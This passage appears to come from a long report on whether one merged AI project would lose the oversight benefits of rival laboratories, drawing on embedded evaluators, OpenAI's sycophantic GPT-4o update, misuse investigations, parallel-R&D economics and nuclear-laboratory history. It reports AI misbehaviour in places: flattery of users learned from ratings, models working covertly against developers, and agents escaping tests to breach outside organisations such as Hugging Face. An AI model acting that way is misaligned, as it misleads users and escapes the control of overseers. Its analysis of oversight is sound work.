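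OpenAI's first agreements, signed in November, are narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the terms for four organisations. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside its models. Nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. thezvi thought the four organisations were good choices and the work was worth doing, but said their access was nothing like an employee's.

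Rivalry partly explains such restrictions. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*) that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would carry those secrets to competitors. One proposal was to stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this account did not fairly describe all its discussions, and that evaluators already known to it would control their conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

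A rule against working at two laboratories would take away one of outsiders' main advantages, which is that they can compare companies that hide things from one another. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. No single company could easily have assembled that list. A merged project's staff could, but the project might withhold findings that would help foreign spies or embarrass the ministers responsible for it.

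Evaluators' independence also depends on their financial ties to the laboratory and on whether its employees feel safe talking to them. Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, an evaluator could spend months at the company and learn very little from them.

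Some testing requires less trust. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Google cannot see the questions an outside evaluator puts to its model, so Google can't train the model to answer them. This works for questions somebody has thought of in advance, but it can't replace conversations in which an engineer mentions that something about the last run bothered her.

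### Rivals, or only testers with access?

Most of these discoveries did not depend on having rival developers. Neither METR nor Redwood builds frontier models, and researchers studying emergent misalignment needed access to models' internals, regardless of who made the models. A single project could keep nearly all of this work going by giving outsiders generous access and permitting some open-weight models. Its safety teams might even cooperate better than those at the present laboratories. Staff from five companies could read one another's transcripts every day, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for a few weeks through developer accounts.

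A single project would find it harder to replace a supply of capable models that behave differently from one another. Researchers can use such models to discover that a test works on only one family, and to have a model from another family review the output of a model under investigation. Open-weight models from outside could partly fill this role, but they would gradually become too weak to follow what the project's best agents were doing. The project could train two families of its own at considerable expense, but they might not stay different under one management, particularly if both teams used the same data and written principles.

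Competition between laboratories also gives evaluators some bargaining power. Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's, and critics of OpenAI's terms can now compare them with the access that METR has at Anthropic. An evaluator that falls out with one company can still work with another, and so can a safety researcher who loses his job. Under a monopoly, either would lose access to all frontier models after a single dispute, and people who expected that might write milder reports.

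Competition does not reliably produce good terms either, since both companies also cited the threat from competitors as a reason to restrict what evaluators could publish. Bostrom's and Coxon's worry about competition also applies to access, because a rival may get ahead while a company spends time answering an evaluator's questions.

A law could give evaluators the protection they now get, unevenly, from having several laboratories to work with. One of the LessWrong critics wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested making it compulsory after any sufficiently serious incident. Such a right would be valuable today, but evaluators would need it far more under a single project. The law would need to be passed before the laboratories merged, because afterwards the government writing it might also own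 the only organisation it applied to.

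## Feedback from users and the detection of misuse

A company can embed only a handful of evaluators, but hundreds of millions of people use its models. Users mostly come across faults while doing something else, like the pharmacist who noticed the confused brand names. The laboratory also learns from people who use a model for fraud or spying, even though they try hard to avoid detection. A single project would have more users than any laboratory has now, but whether it learned more would depend on which signals reached it and whether anyone outside could tell when it had misread them.

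### How OpenAI learns from use

The fullest public description of this learning is OpenAI's apology, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how the company came to release an update that flattered its users and describes its usual procedure.

In about a year, OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Each update combined many small changes that staff had tested separately. Before a release, OpenAI tests the new version on fixed sets of questions and checks its safety. It then runs an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. Staff look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and patterns of use.

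Experienced staff also spend a lot of time chatting with each new model, in sessions they call "vibe checks". These testers know the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, but OpenAI says the work also takes judgement and taste. The skill of telling whether a particular conversation lives up to the written rules is very close to what Scott meant by metis.

OpenAI also uses user ratings to train its models. During reinforcement learning, it scores a model's answers with several weighted reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. In the April 2025 update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

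### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, encouraged their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user complained on OpenAI's forum, under *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine. By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

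OpenAI gave two explanations within days of each other. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and hadn't allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It added that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users, and thanked everyone who had spoken up.

In its second, more revealing account, of 2 May, OpenAI said it had made several changes at once, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone. Its early assessment was that the changes did the damage in combination, by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new signal from ratings could also favour agreeable answers.

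The tests had generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. No test before release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some of the expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. (DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* claims that the testers had been told to concentrate on tone and style, but OpenAI's account does not go that far.)

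OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a vague unease about the model. It relied on the results because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the "vibe checks", in which people try the model and judge informally how it behaves.

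The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this update because it counted thumbs-ups, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A model that has learned to please its raters will do well when similar people rate it again. The testers used a different standard, so they could notice something the ratings would not show.

In this episode, the testers' unwritten judgement clearly caught what measurement missed, but one case doesn't show how reliable such judgement usually is, or that a laboratory should always follow it. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they thought every second version was slightly off, acting on their doubts would have blocked a lot of good work.

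OpenAI has since turned part of this practical knowledge into a procedure. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its reviews, would let personality problems block a release even when the evidence was only qualitative, and might let volunteers try some versions early. Anyone can now look for flattery, as they can for the eye tremor in Scott's story of the syphilis doctor, but the new tests won't help with faults that nobody has named yet.

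OpenAI also learned that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year before. This use had not been a primary focus for the company, but millions of separate decisions by users had made it important. Von Hippel's argument that users know their own needs better than producers do applies here, though OpenAI learned of this need partly by getting something badly wrong.

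Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes a role for rivals. The testers were employees, and the complaints came from its own users. OpenAI says it relied on early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, so outsiders cannot tell how much the public complaints sped up the reversal. A single project could have had all of these sources of feedback. It might have been slower to act on them, since unhappy users could not have switched to a competitor, but it might also have had less reason to seek thumbs-up ratings in the first place.

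### Customers who leave

A monopoly would keep most of the ways in which laboratories learn from ordinary users, with one large exception.

| Signal | What it can reveal | How it misleads | Under a monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of use | What people really do with a model | Heavy use can mean satisfaction or repeated failure | Kept, and more complete |
| Ratings and A/B tests | Which of two answers or versions people prefer | They favour answers that please immediately | Kept |
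| Expert testers | Odd behaviour that no test measures | Testers may not be able to say what is wrong | Kept, if managers listen |
| Complaints | Faults that annoy people enough to report | Loud groups count for too much, and complaints can be fake | Kept, with less pressure to respond |
| Customers who leave | That a competitor offers something better | They seldom explain why | Mostly lost |

An A/B test can compare only versions that a company has thought of and been willing to build. A customer who leaves for a competitor is comparing the company's model with one that its managers may never have considered, or may have rejected. Claude models, for example, refuse factual questions more readily than o3. Some customers will prefer that caution and others will prefer o3's extra answers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI can see which customers they gain and lose. A monopoly that chose one policy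 for all its models would get complaints about it, but its managers could reply that the alternative would be worse.

Customers spend time and money to switch, so switching is better evidence of a real preference than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. But it is slow, and it probably would not have helped with the flattering update, because people in the A/B test liked that version. In the short run, a flattering model might well have drawn customers away from franker ones. Rivals might then have copied it, since competition for users rewards whatever users choose, including things they later regret.

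Customers' choices between models are probably a more useful signal where a mistake costs the customer money. A translation agency that has to correct every tenth page will notice which model's output needs fewer fixes, and flattery will not keep it as a customer. A monopoly could recover some of this signal by licensing its models to many firms and watching which firms customers choose. But those firms would all sell the same underlying model, so customers could show that they disliked a product but not that they would prefer a different kind of model. Older open-weight models would give them some choice, but those models would fall further behind each year.

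A single project could also sell several versions of its AI and let people switch between them. It would learn more from their choices than from ratings, as long as the versions were really different.

### How investigators find people who hide

Unlike ordinary users, who want the company to know what annoyed them, fraudsters want it to see nothing unusual. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators get leads from detection software, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. They study the activity, try to establish who is behind it, ban the accounts and use what they have learned to improve the company's defences. In one study of 832 accounts it had banned over a year for breaking its rules on hacking, Anthropic said it had found them through automated safeguards and investigations. It fed the results into its classifiers, programs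 that flag suspicious use.

Classifiers can't catch all misuse, because many requests that help a criminal are harmless in themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives the examples of translating a text, modifying code and creating a website. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns in what an actor does over time and tries not to judge requests in isolation.

The clearest example is a network of fake dating apps described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Users of the apps saw about three AI-run profiles for every real person and could not tell which was which. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the fake profiles in two weeks. The instructions it received looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed the deception or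 how the apps made money, so someone had to see the whole operation to recognise it as fraud.

Much of an investigator's skill is noticing habits. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency partly because the sites shared one technical set-up and several published nearly identical articles within three minutes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group that claimed to work for a company in Hong Kong but wrote its requests in simplified Chinese characters, which are typical of mainland China. An investigator who didn't know that Hong Kong normally uses traditional characters would miss the clue.

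The companies codify such habits in automatic detectors, but the people they are watching can learn the signs and avoid them. After months of online talk about long dashes as a sign of AI writing, one scam network asked ChatGPT to remove them. A list of signs becomes less useful once criminals learn what is on it, so a company needs people who are still working on new cases. Scott's requirement of ongoing experimentation applies especially strongly here, because criminals are actively trying to make the existing knowledge useless.

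Banning accounts doesn't stop misuse for long either. One man in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated among 29 Claude accounts. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Alibaba was copying Claude's reasoning through nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and quickly switched to a second set when Anthropic banned them.

### What victims and outside researchers contribute

Anthropic can often see an influence campaign before anything appears on social media. Once the campaign is public, Anthropic has to rely on public sources, other companies' data and published reports to follow it. OpenAI has the same difficulty with fraud. It found a group that impersonated law firms and offered to recover money for fraud victims. The group's messages suggested that it had taken thousands of dollars from individual victims, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated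 firms had issued public warnings about the scam.

Anthropic's 2026 report describes nine influence operations and gives an idea of how much outsiders contribute to detecting misuse. Anthropic found seven through its own detection and investigations. The other two began with tips, one from OpenAI and one from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner.

OpenAI's tip led to one person in Kenya who produced political posts in batches of 50. Anthropic put this operation on the lowest step of a six-step scale of reach, because it influenced nobody outside its own network. The researchers' tip led to a Russian-speaking operator who supplied a radio station in the Central African Republic with daily pro-Russian material. Anthropic put that operation on the fourth step, the highest rating it gave. Anthropic chose these nine cases because they were notable,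 so the proportions may not hold more widely. They suggest that a monopoly could find most operations itself, and that the outsiders it would most need are people who know the places where the harm happens.

Reports from the public need checking, however, because a simple count of complaints would include false ones. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a set of apparently fake accounts on X whose owners claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI said the claims were entirely false and linked the accounts to a campaign that probably came from China.

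OpenAI was investigating an attack on its own reputation, which gave it a conflict of interest even if its findings were right. Those findings had some independent support, because X appeared to have suspended the accounts without OpenAI's help. A single project would face the same conflict whenever anyone accused it of a leak, and it would have more power than OpenAI to make its own version the official one.

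### Operations that use several companies' models

Investigators at one company often see only part of an operation. In October 2025 OpenAI described a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for another company's video model. It had also banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to explore automating more of their work with DeepSeek. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), OpenAI's principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, said this use of multiple AI tools left investigators with "just a glimpse" of how an actor was using a particular model.

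The dating apps divided their work in a similar way. Claude held the conversations, a smaller model from another provider suggested replies for the real people on the apps to send, and a third model produced pictures. Anthropic told the other AI companies what it had found and gave Apple and Google details about the apps in their stores.

This kind of sharing has had some success in both directions. In 2024, OpenAI banned the people behind an influence operation it called "A2Z". When Anthropic later published a report on an operation it had stopped, OpenAI's investigators realised that the same actor was responsible, and thanked Anthropic for the detail that made the connection possible. In the Kenyan case, someone OpenAI had already dealt with came back, OpenAI warned Anthropic, and Anthropic found related activity on its own service.

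The companies mostly share what they call indicators, such as web addresses, account names and technical traces that would help another firm recognise the same actor. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded a standing industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Its aims include sharing information about AI risks among companies and with governments. The companies also read one another's publications. In the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI called itself only one part of the AI world and welcomed the reports from Google and Anthropic that gave a fuller picture.

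Investigators can easily send each other an indicator, but it is harder to pass on a sense that two operations are alike. In a single project they could do this much more easily, because they could look at the same records together. They could also close all of an actor's accounts on the day they recognised him. At present, when one company bans someone, he may move to a competitor and operate there until that company recognises him or receives a warning.

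On the other hand, several teams give an actor several chances of being caught. Suppose three companies each have a 30 per cent chance of recognising an actor who uses all three, and that they work independently. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 per cent.

A single project would have to raise its own chance from 30 to 66 per cent to do as well as the three companies. In a case like the dating apps, its fuller view might raise its chance that much, since it would have the conversations, the suggested replies and the pictures in one place. If an actor used only one model, the fuller view would add nothing. The calculation also assumes that a company that detects the actor tells the other two. If it doesn't, the actor loses a third of his tools and can continue with the rest.

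### What a monopoly would still not see

Even a complete view of one project's models would miss everything people do with models they run on their own computers. OpenAI's February 2026 report gives an example. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. Other reports the user submitted mentioned teams experimenting with open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines.

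OpenAI learned about the campaign only because the user came back for help with the paperwork. Its investigators then found the campaign's hashtags and cartoons on several websites, where hardly anyone had looked at them.

If a single project banned new open-weight models, this blind spot would gradually shrink as the existing ones became outdated, but the project could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. A national monopoly also would not see what foreign developers' customers were doing.

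A single owner would also have to protect the most weakly safeguarded model it still offered. Anthropic says that staff at Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried to copy the hacking skills of its Fable model but gave up when strengthened safeguards hindered them. They turned instead, it says, to another American company's leading model and to Claude Opus 4.6, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. Anthropic already owned Opus 4.6, and merging with the other American company would have removed that company's model as an alternative only if the merged company had also raised the model's safeguards to Fable's standard.

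### When the customer is a government

Many of the people in these reports were working for states, which complicates the question of who owns a single project. Anthropic linked one influence campaign to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence. It also found that a consultant, who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service, had used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. He designed it to get round the legal requirement for a court order. Anthropic banned him, but the finished system used locally run models and kept working.

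A private company could investigate these governments and publish what it found. Investigators at a state-run project would find this harder if the customer were their own country's police, or an ally's. They might have evidence but no permission to publish it. They might not even classify the activity as misuse, since the agency concerned could help write the rules. An international project with many members would have less reason to protect any one of them, although members often prefer not to scrutinize one another.

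A project that held nearly everyone's conversations could find more fraudsters, but its owner would also be tempted to use those records to find critics. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics. Several of the operations that Anthropic stopped were attempts by states to find critics through their social media posts, which contain far less private information.

Private companies also have a stake in what they report. Anthropic gains when it exposes Chinese developers that copy its models, and OpenAI gains when it can attribute criticism to foreign agents. But outsiders can compare their accounts. In its 2025 report, OpenAI noted overlaps between its cases and work by the security firms Trellix, Proofpoint and Volexity. In one case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent fraudulent messages. Those firms don't build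 frontier models, so they could still check a single project's claims about hacking, but not its claims about what happened inside its own systems. No second laboratory would have comparable records in which to recognise the same actor.

### Who noticed the 2026 failures

A laboratory has to detect abuse by its own models as well as by criminals. In the summer of 2026, several companies found that their models had got out of tests and into other people's systems. The order in which people discovered this is relevant to both sides of the argument.

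| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The first of several breaches of outside organisations by Anthropic's models during misconfigured tests |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models have breached three organisations |

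Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. This favours keeping knowledge spread across organisations, because Hugging Face had its own records and security staff and could publish without asking OpenAI. The earlier warning signs inside OpenAI had not been enough to prevent the attack.

But Hugging Face made the discovery as a victim, and it would have been a victim even if OpenAI had had no competitors. A monopoly's agents could also attack outside companies, which would presumably notice. The danger would be greater if the project could stop victims from disclosing attacks. A government that treated its AI project as a military secret might classify the attack, and a victim that depended on the project for its own models might prefer to settle quietly.

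The rest of the timeline is less favourable to the present arrangement. Anthropic's breaches went back to April. Meta and Google also disclosed similar test failures, and the companies made their separate announcements over about two months. They had all made roughly the same mistake of trusting that a test was sealed off from the real world when it wasn't. If Anthropic had recognised its first breach at once and warned everybody, OpenAI would have had nearly three months to check its own tests before the attack on Hugging Face.

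It is unclear how much of that delay was due to rivalry. A company can't warn others about a breach it hasn't noticed, and a merged project with the same habits might also have missed the one in April. If all its teams had used the same test design, one wrong setting could have caused every failure at once. Still, once someone in the project had understood the first breach, the other teams could have heard about it that afternoon, without lawyers or press officers weighing the harm to the company's reputation.

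Separate companies could get most of that speed from a rule that gave them, say, three days to report any test that reached an outside system. They would have to report to the other developers as well as to a regulator, and it would have to be safe to do so before they knew all the facts. OpenAI took four days to find out that Hugging Face's announcement was about its own agents.

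## Rival teams inside a single project

A reporting rule would leave the companies separate. Supporters of a single project argue instead that it could maintain variety by funding several teams, letting them pursue different methods and having them test one another's models. Two teams with the same employer could do most of what rival laboratories now do for one another. Whether this works depends on how different the teams can remain and who has the power to shut one down.

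### Three prototypes of one fighter

More than sixty years ago, economists worked out the case for paying several teams to do the same job. Richard Nelson studied weapons development for RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In 1961 he illustrated his argument with a hypothetical fighter aircraft. Scherer (2011) goes through the figures in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*.

Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and fly. The test flights show whether the design is good, which has a probability of 0.4, or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months of development. A poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. Suppose the Air Force builds *n* prototypes at once and develops a good one if it has one. Its average cost in millions of dollars, C, and its average wait in months, T, are then

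C(n) = 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6^n

T(n) = 40 + 30 × 0.6^n

where 0.6^n is the chance that every prototype turns out poor.

| Prototypes | Average cost ($ million) | Average wait (months) | Cost plus $1 million per month of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

The second prototype saves more than it costs, because it makes the Air Force less likely to end up with a poor design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, as Nelson assumed, three prototypes are best. He concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

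Most of the gain from rival teams comes from the second and third attempts. This strengthens the case for a single project, which could more easily support two or three serious teams than five.

Scherer points out that Nelson left out a cheaper method: building one prototype at a time and stopping at the first good one. With up to three attempts in sequence, the average cost falls to $80.4 million, but the wait rises to 65.7 months. Parallel teams therefore mainly save time. A monopoly with no close rival would need speed less, and its accountants could reasonably question paying three teams at once. One team trying the same three methods in turn would cost less, but the project would then have nobody who had learned the work separately.

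Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, argued that parallel projects make most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Frontier AI probably involves large advances and plenty of uncertainty, but good cheap prototypes are harder to find. The nearest equivalent is a small or medium-sized training run, and Hugging Face's small runs appeared normal even though they contained the fault that later ruined the large one.

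Like the earlier sums about one attempt or five, Nelson's arithmetic works only if the designs can fail independently.

### Doctors who hear too much

Scherer found that running parallel projects becomes more attractive when the teams can learn from one another as they work. Teams in a single project could do this every day, while rival companies can't. But the philosopher Kevin Zollman has argued that a group can share its results too freely.

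Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated a group of researchers choosing between two options. They are usually described as doctors choosing between an old drug, which works for half of patients, and a new one, which works for 50.1 per cent. The doctors know only that the new drug is either very slightly better or very slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random opinion. In each of many rounds, she gives 1,000 patients the drug she thinks is better, then revises her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she talks to.

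A doctor who prescribes the old drug learns nothing about the new one. If every doctor abandons the new drug, no more evidence about it arrives and the group never discovers its mistake. This can easily happen when the difference is this small, since the better drug will cure fewer than 500 of 1,000 patients about 46 per cent of the time. When every doctor sees every result, a run of bad luck can discourage them all at once. When the doctors are arranged in a ring and each sees only her two neighbours' results and her own, some miss the bad news, keep prescribing the new drug and eventually win the others back. The ring takes longer to agree but is more likely to agree on the right drug.

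Five laboratories that keep secrets from one another resemble the ring. In a merged project, everyone might hear the same day that a new training method had disappointed in its first two trials, and nobody might try it again. On this account, some of the secrecy that looks wasteful to supporters of a merger could protect ideas that need more time to show results.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulation with a much wider range of numbers and found that the advantage of sharing less mostly disappeared. With ten doctors and a new drug that worked 51 per cent of the time, the ring's success rate was less than 2 percentage points higher than the fully connected group's. At 52.5 per cent or above, there was no difference. A larger group also removed most of the benefit, even with Zollman's original drugs. With 100 doctors, the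 connected group found the better drug 99.12 per cent of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. The ring always found it, but needed 1,977 rounds.

In these models, sharing less therefore helps only when learning is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, little data in each round and options that are nearly equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone can say which real communities fit that description. A handful of AI teams comparing similar methods with a few very expensive runs might well fit it, so the reply from Rosenstock and colleagues weakens Zollman's argument less for AI than for science in general.

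Their better objection is that a group can protect unpopular ideas without hiding evidence. It can ask for more data before it drops an idea, or keep some people working on the option that looks worse. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, members of the group try the option they think is worse with a fixed probability. The ring did better when that probability was 5 per cent, but the fully connected group did better when it was 35 per cent. These differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognise.

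Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that a group also keeps its variety if its members are stubborn because they start with extreme opinions, although a group that is both stubborn and poorly informed never settles the question. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea to groups in general, and argues that many known ways of improving teamwork succeed because they preserve different solutions for longer.

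This is fairly encouraging for a single project. Its teams could share every result, as long as each had to devote a substantial share of its chips to methods the others had given up on.

### Five reviewers with one blind spot

Rival teams should also catch one another's mistakes. If a reviewer has a probability *p* of finding a flaw, and *n* reviewers work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

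P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.3, at least one of five reviewers finds the flaw with probability 0.83. The earlier estimate for three companies looking for the same criminal used the same formula and also assumed independence.

Colleagues who use the same tools and had the same training are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that a share *s* of all flaws is invisible to every one of them. A reviewer who finds 30 per cent of all flaws, but can see only 80 per cent of them, must be finding 37.5 per cent of those she can see. The formula becomes

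P = (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − p/(1 − s))^n].

| Reviewers | No shared blind spot | A fifth of flaws invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.999 | just under 0.80 |

The project can never get past 0.80, however many reviewers of the same kind it hires. A sixth would raise the figure from 0.72 to 0.75. An outsider with different tools, who also finds 30 per cent of flaws but doesn't share the blind spot, would raise it to 0.81, higher than any number of extra insiders could.

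AI developers certainly miss some flaws in their own work, though nobody knows how many. Anthropic discovered one when its auditing software, built for Claude, made OpenAI's models misuse their tools. Engineers in other fields have tried to avoid shared faults by having separate people write separate programs for the same job. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, a collection of essays on technology, notes that this protects less than one might expect, because separate programmers sometimes make equivalent errors of logic. Separate companies whose engineers went to the same universities and read the same papers will share blind spots too, though smaller ones than a single project would have.

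### Five routes to the bomb

The best real test of rival teams within a monopoly is the American nuclear weapons programme. It started with a single wartime project in which, according to Scherer, the authorities initially backed five methods of producing the material for a bomb. In May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million. Four of the methods went into production.

It would have been hard to pick the winner early, since the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the favourites were gaseous diffusion and centrifuges. Less than a year later the project gave up its centrifuge plant because the method had proved too difficult, and it made the material for the Hiroshima bomb by combining diffusion with electromagnetic separation. Centrifuges later became the preferred method of poorer countries, so the idea was sound, but the project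 could not make it work in time.

The project also had two designs for the bomb itself. The physicists had planned to use a gun that fired one piece of nuclear material into another, but this would not work with plutonium. For plutonium, they had to develop implosion, in which explosives squeeze a sphere of the metal. Both designs were ready by August 1945.

A monopoly can therefore run rival approaches well. But this one was in a desperate hurry and had a great deal of money, and by Nelson's arithmetic, parallel work is most worthwhile under those conditions. The wartime record is thus poor evidence of what a project would do once the people running it felt safe.

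### Livermore and Los Alamos

In 1952, following a dispute over the hydrogen bomb, the government founded a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, as a permanent rival to Los Alamos. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, writes that the new designers had access to all the explicit knowledge at Los Alamos, but their first two tests still failed. One explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held the device.

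Livermore's two embarrassing failures came partly from inexperience, but also from its designers' desire to build weapons completely unlike those of Los Alamos, using unfamiliar materials and techniques. A nervous manager would have told them to copy the older laboratory or would have closed the new one. The government tolerated the failures and gained a second group of people who knew how to design a weapon. At Zelenograd, by contrast, Soviet officials had directed all the work themselves.

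For the rest of the Cold War the two laboratories regularly competed to design new warheads. Each worked with its own branch of Sandia, a third laboratory, which engineered the non-nuclear parts. In the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), an expert committee said the innovations from these contests illustrated the value of independent teams that tackle the same problem with different methods, and it advised both laboratories to keep their own design capabilities.

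The committee found few cases in which one laboratory's review of another's work had led to a major change of course, though one review improved the scientists' understanding of how plutonium ages. It thought this was partly because the designers were usually right. It also believed that much of the benefit came before a review began, because designers who knew that experts would examine their work recalculated everything and found their own errors.

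The National Academies committee also looked for problems that reviews had missed and found no clear examples. This is only partly reassuring, because a fault in a weapon that nobody detonates can stay hidden for decades.

Rivalry under one owner can also do harm. A contest to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead produced innovative designs but left deep resentment between the laboratories and mistrust of the agency that ran them. The committee blamed the rules, under which experts from each laboratory had no chance to criticise the other's ideas, or to answer criticism of their own, before the final presentation to officials. Senior staff at both laboratories still supported design contests, but wanted clear rules from the start.

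### Why the plans were not enough

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi asked whether the skill of designing nuclear weapons could disappear altogether. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, including designers and computer modelling specialists, and kept to unclassified matters.

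The laboratories had put much of their knowledge into programs that simulate a nuclear explosion, some up to a million lines long. The designers insisted that human judgement was still needed. According to Dennis, it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War only about 50 people had reached that level. Between 10 and 30 per cent of American tests served to check the programs' predictions, and designers were often happy with a result within 25 per cent of the prediction.

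MacKenzie and Spinardi also drew on historical evidence. In their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists had Stalin's full support but took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

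These delays make unwritten skill look more important than it is. The Soviet Union had to build a whole nuclear industry in a country ruined by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. The failures at Livermore are better evidence, since its designers had the same country, the same secrets and an existing industry, though they were also attempting something new. Together the cases suggest that documents alone save a newcomer less time than one would expect, but they don't show how much less.

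MacKenzie and Spinardi expected the skill to fade if design and testing stopped. After perhaps two generations, the people who had it would be dead, and their successors would have to reinvent the weapon with the old plans as a guide. They thought this would be slow and difficult, but did not rule out someone building a crude device fairly quickly.

### After the tests stopped

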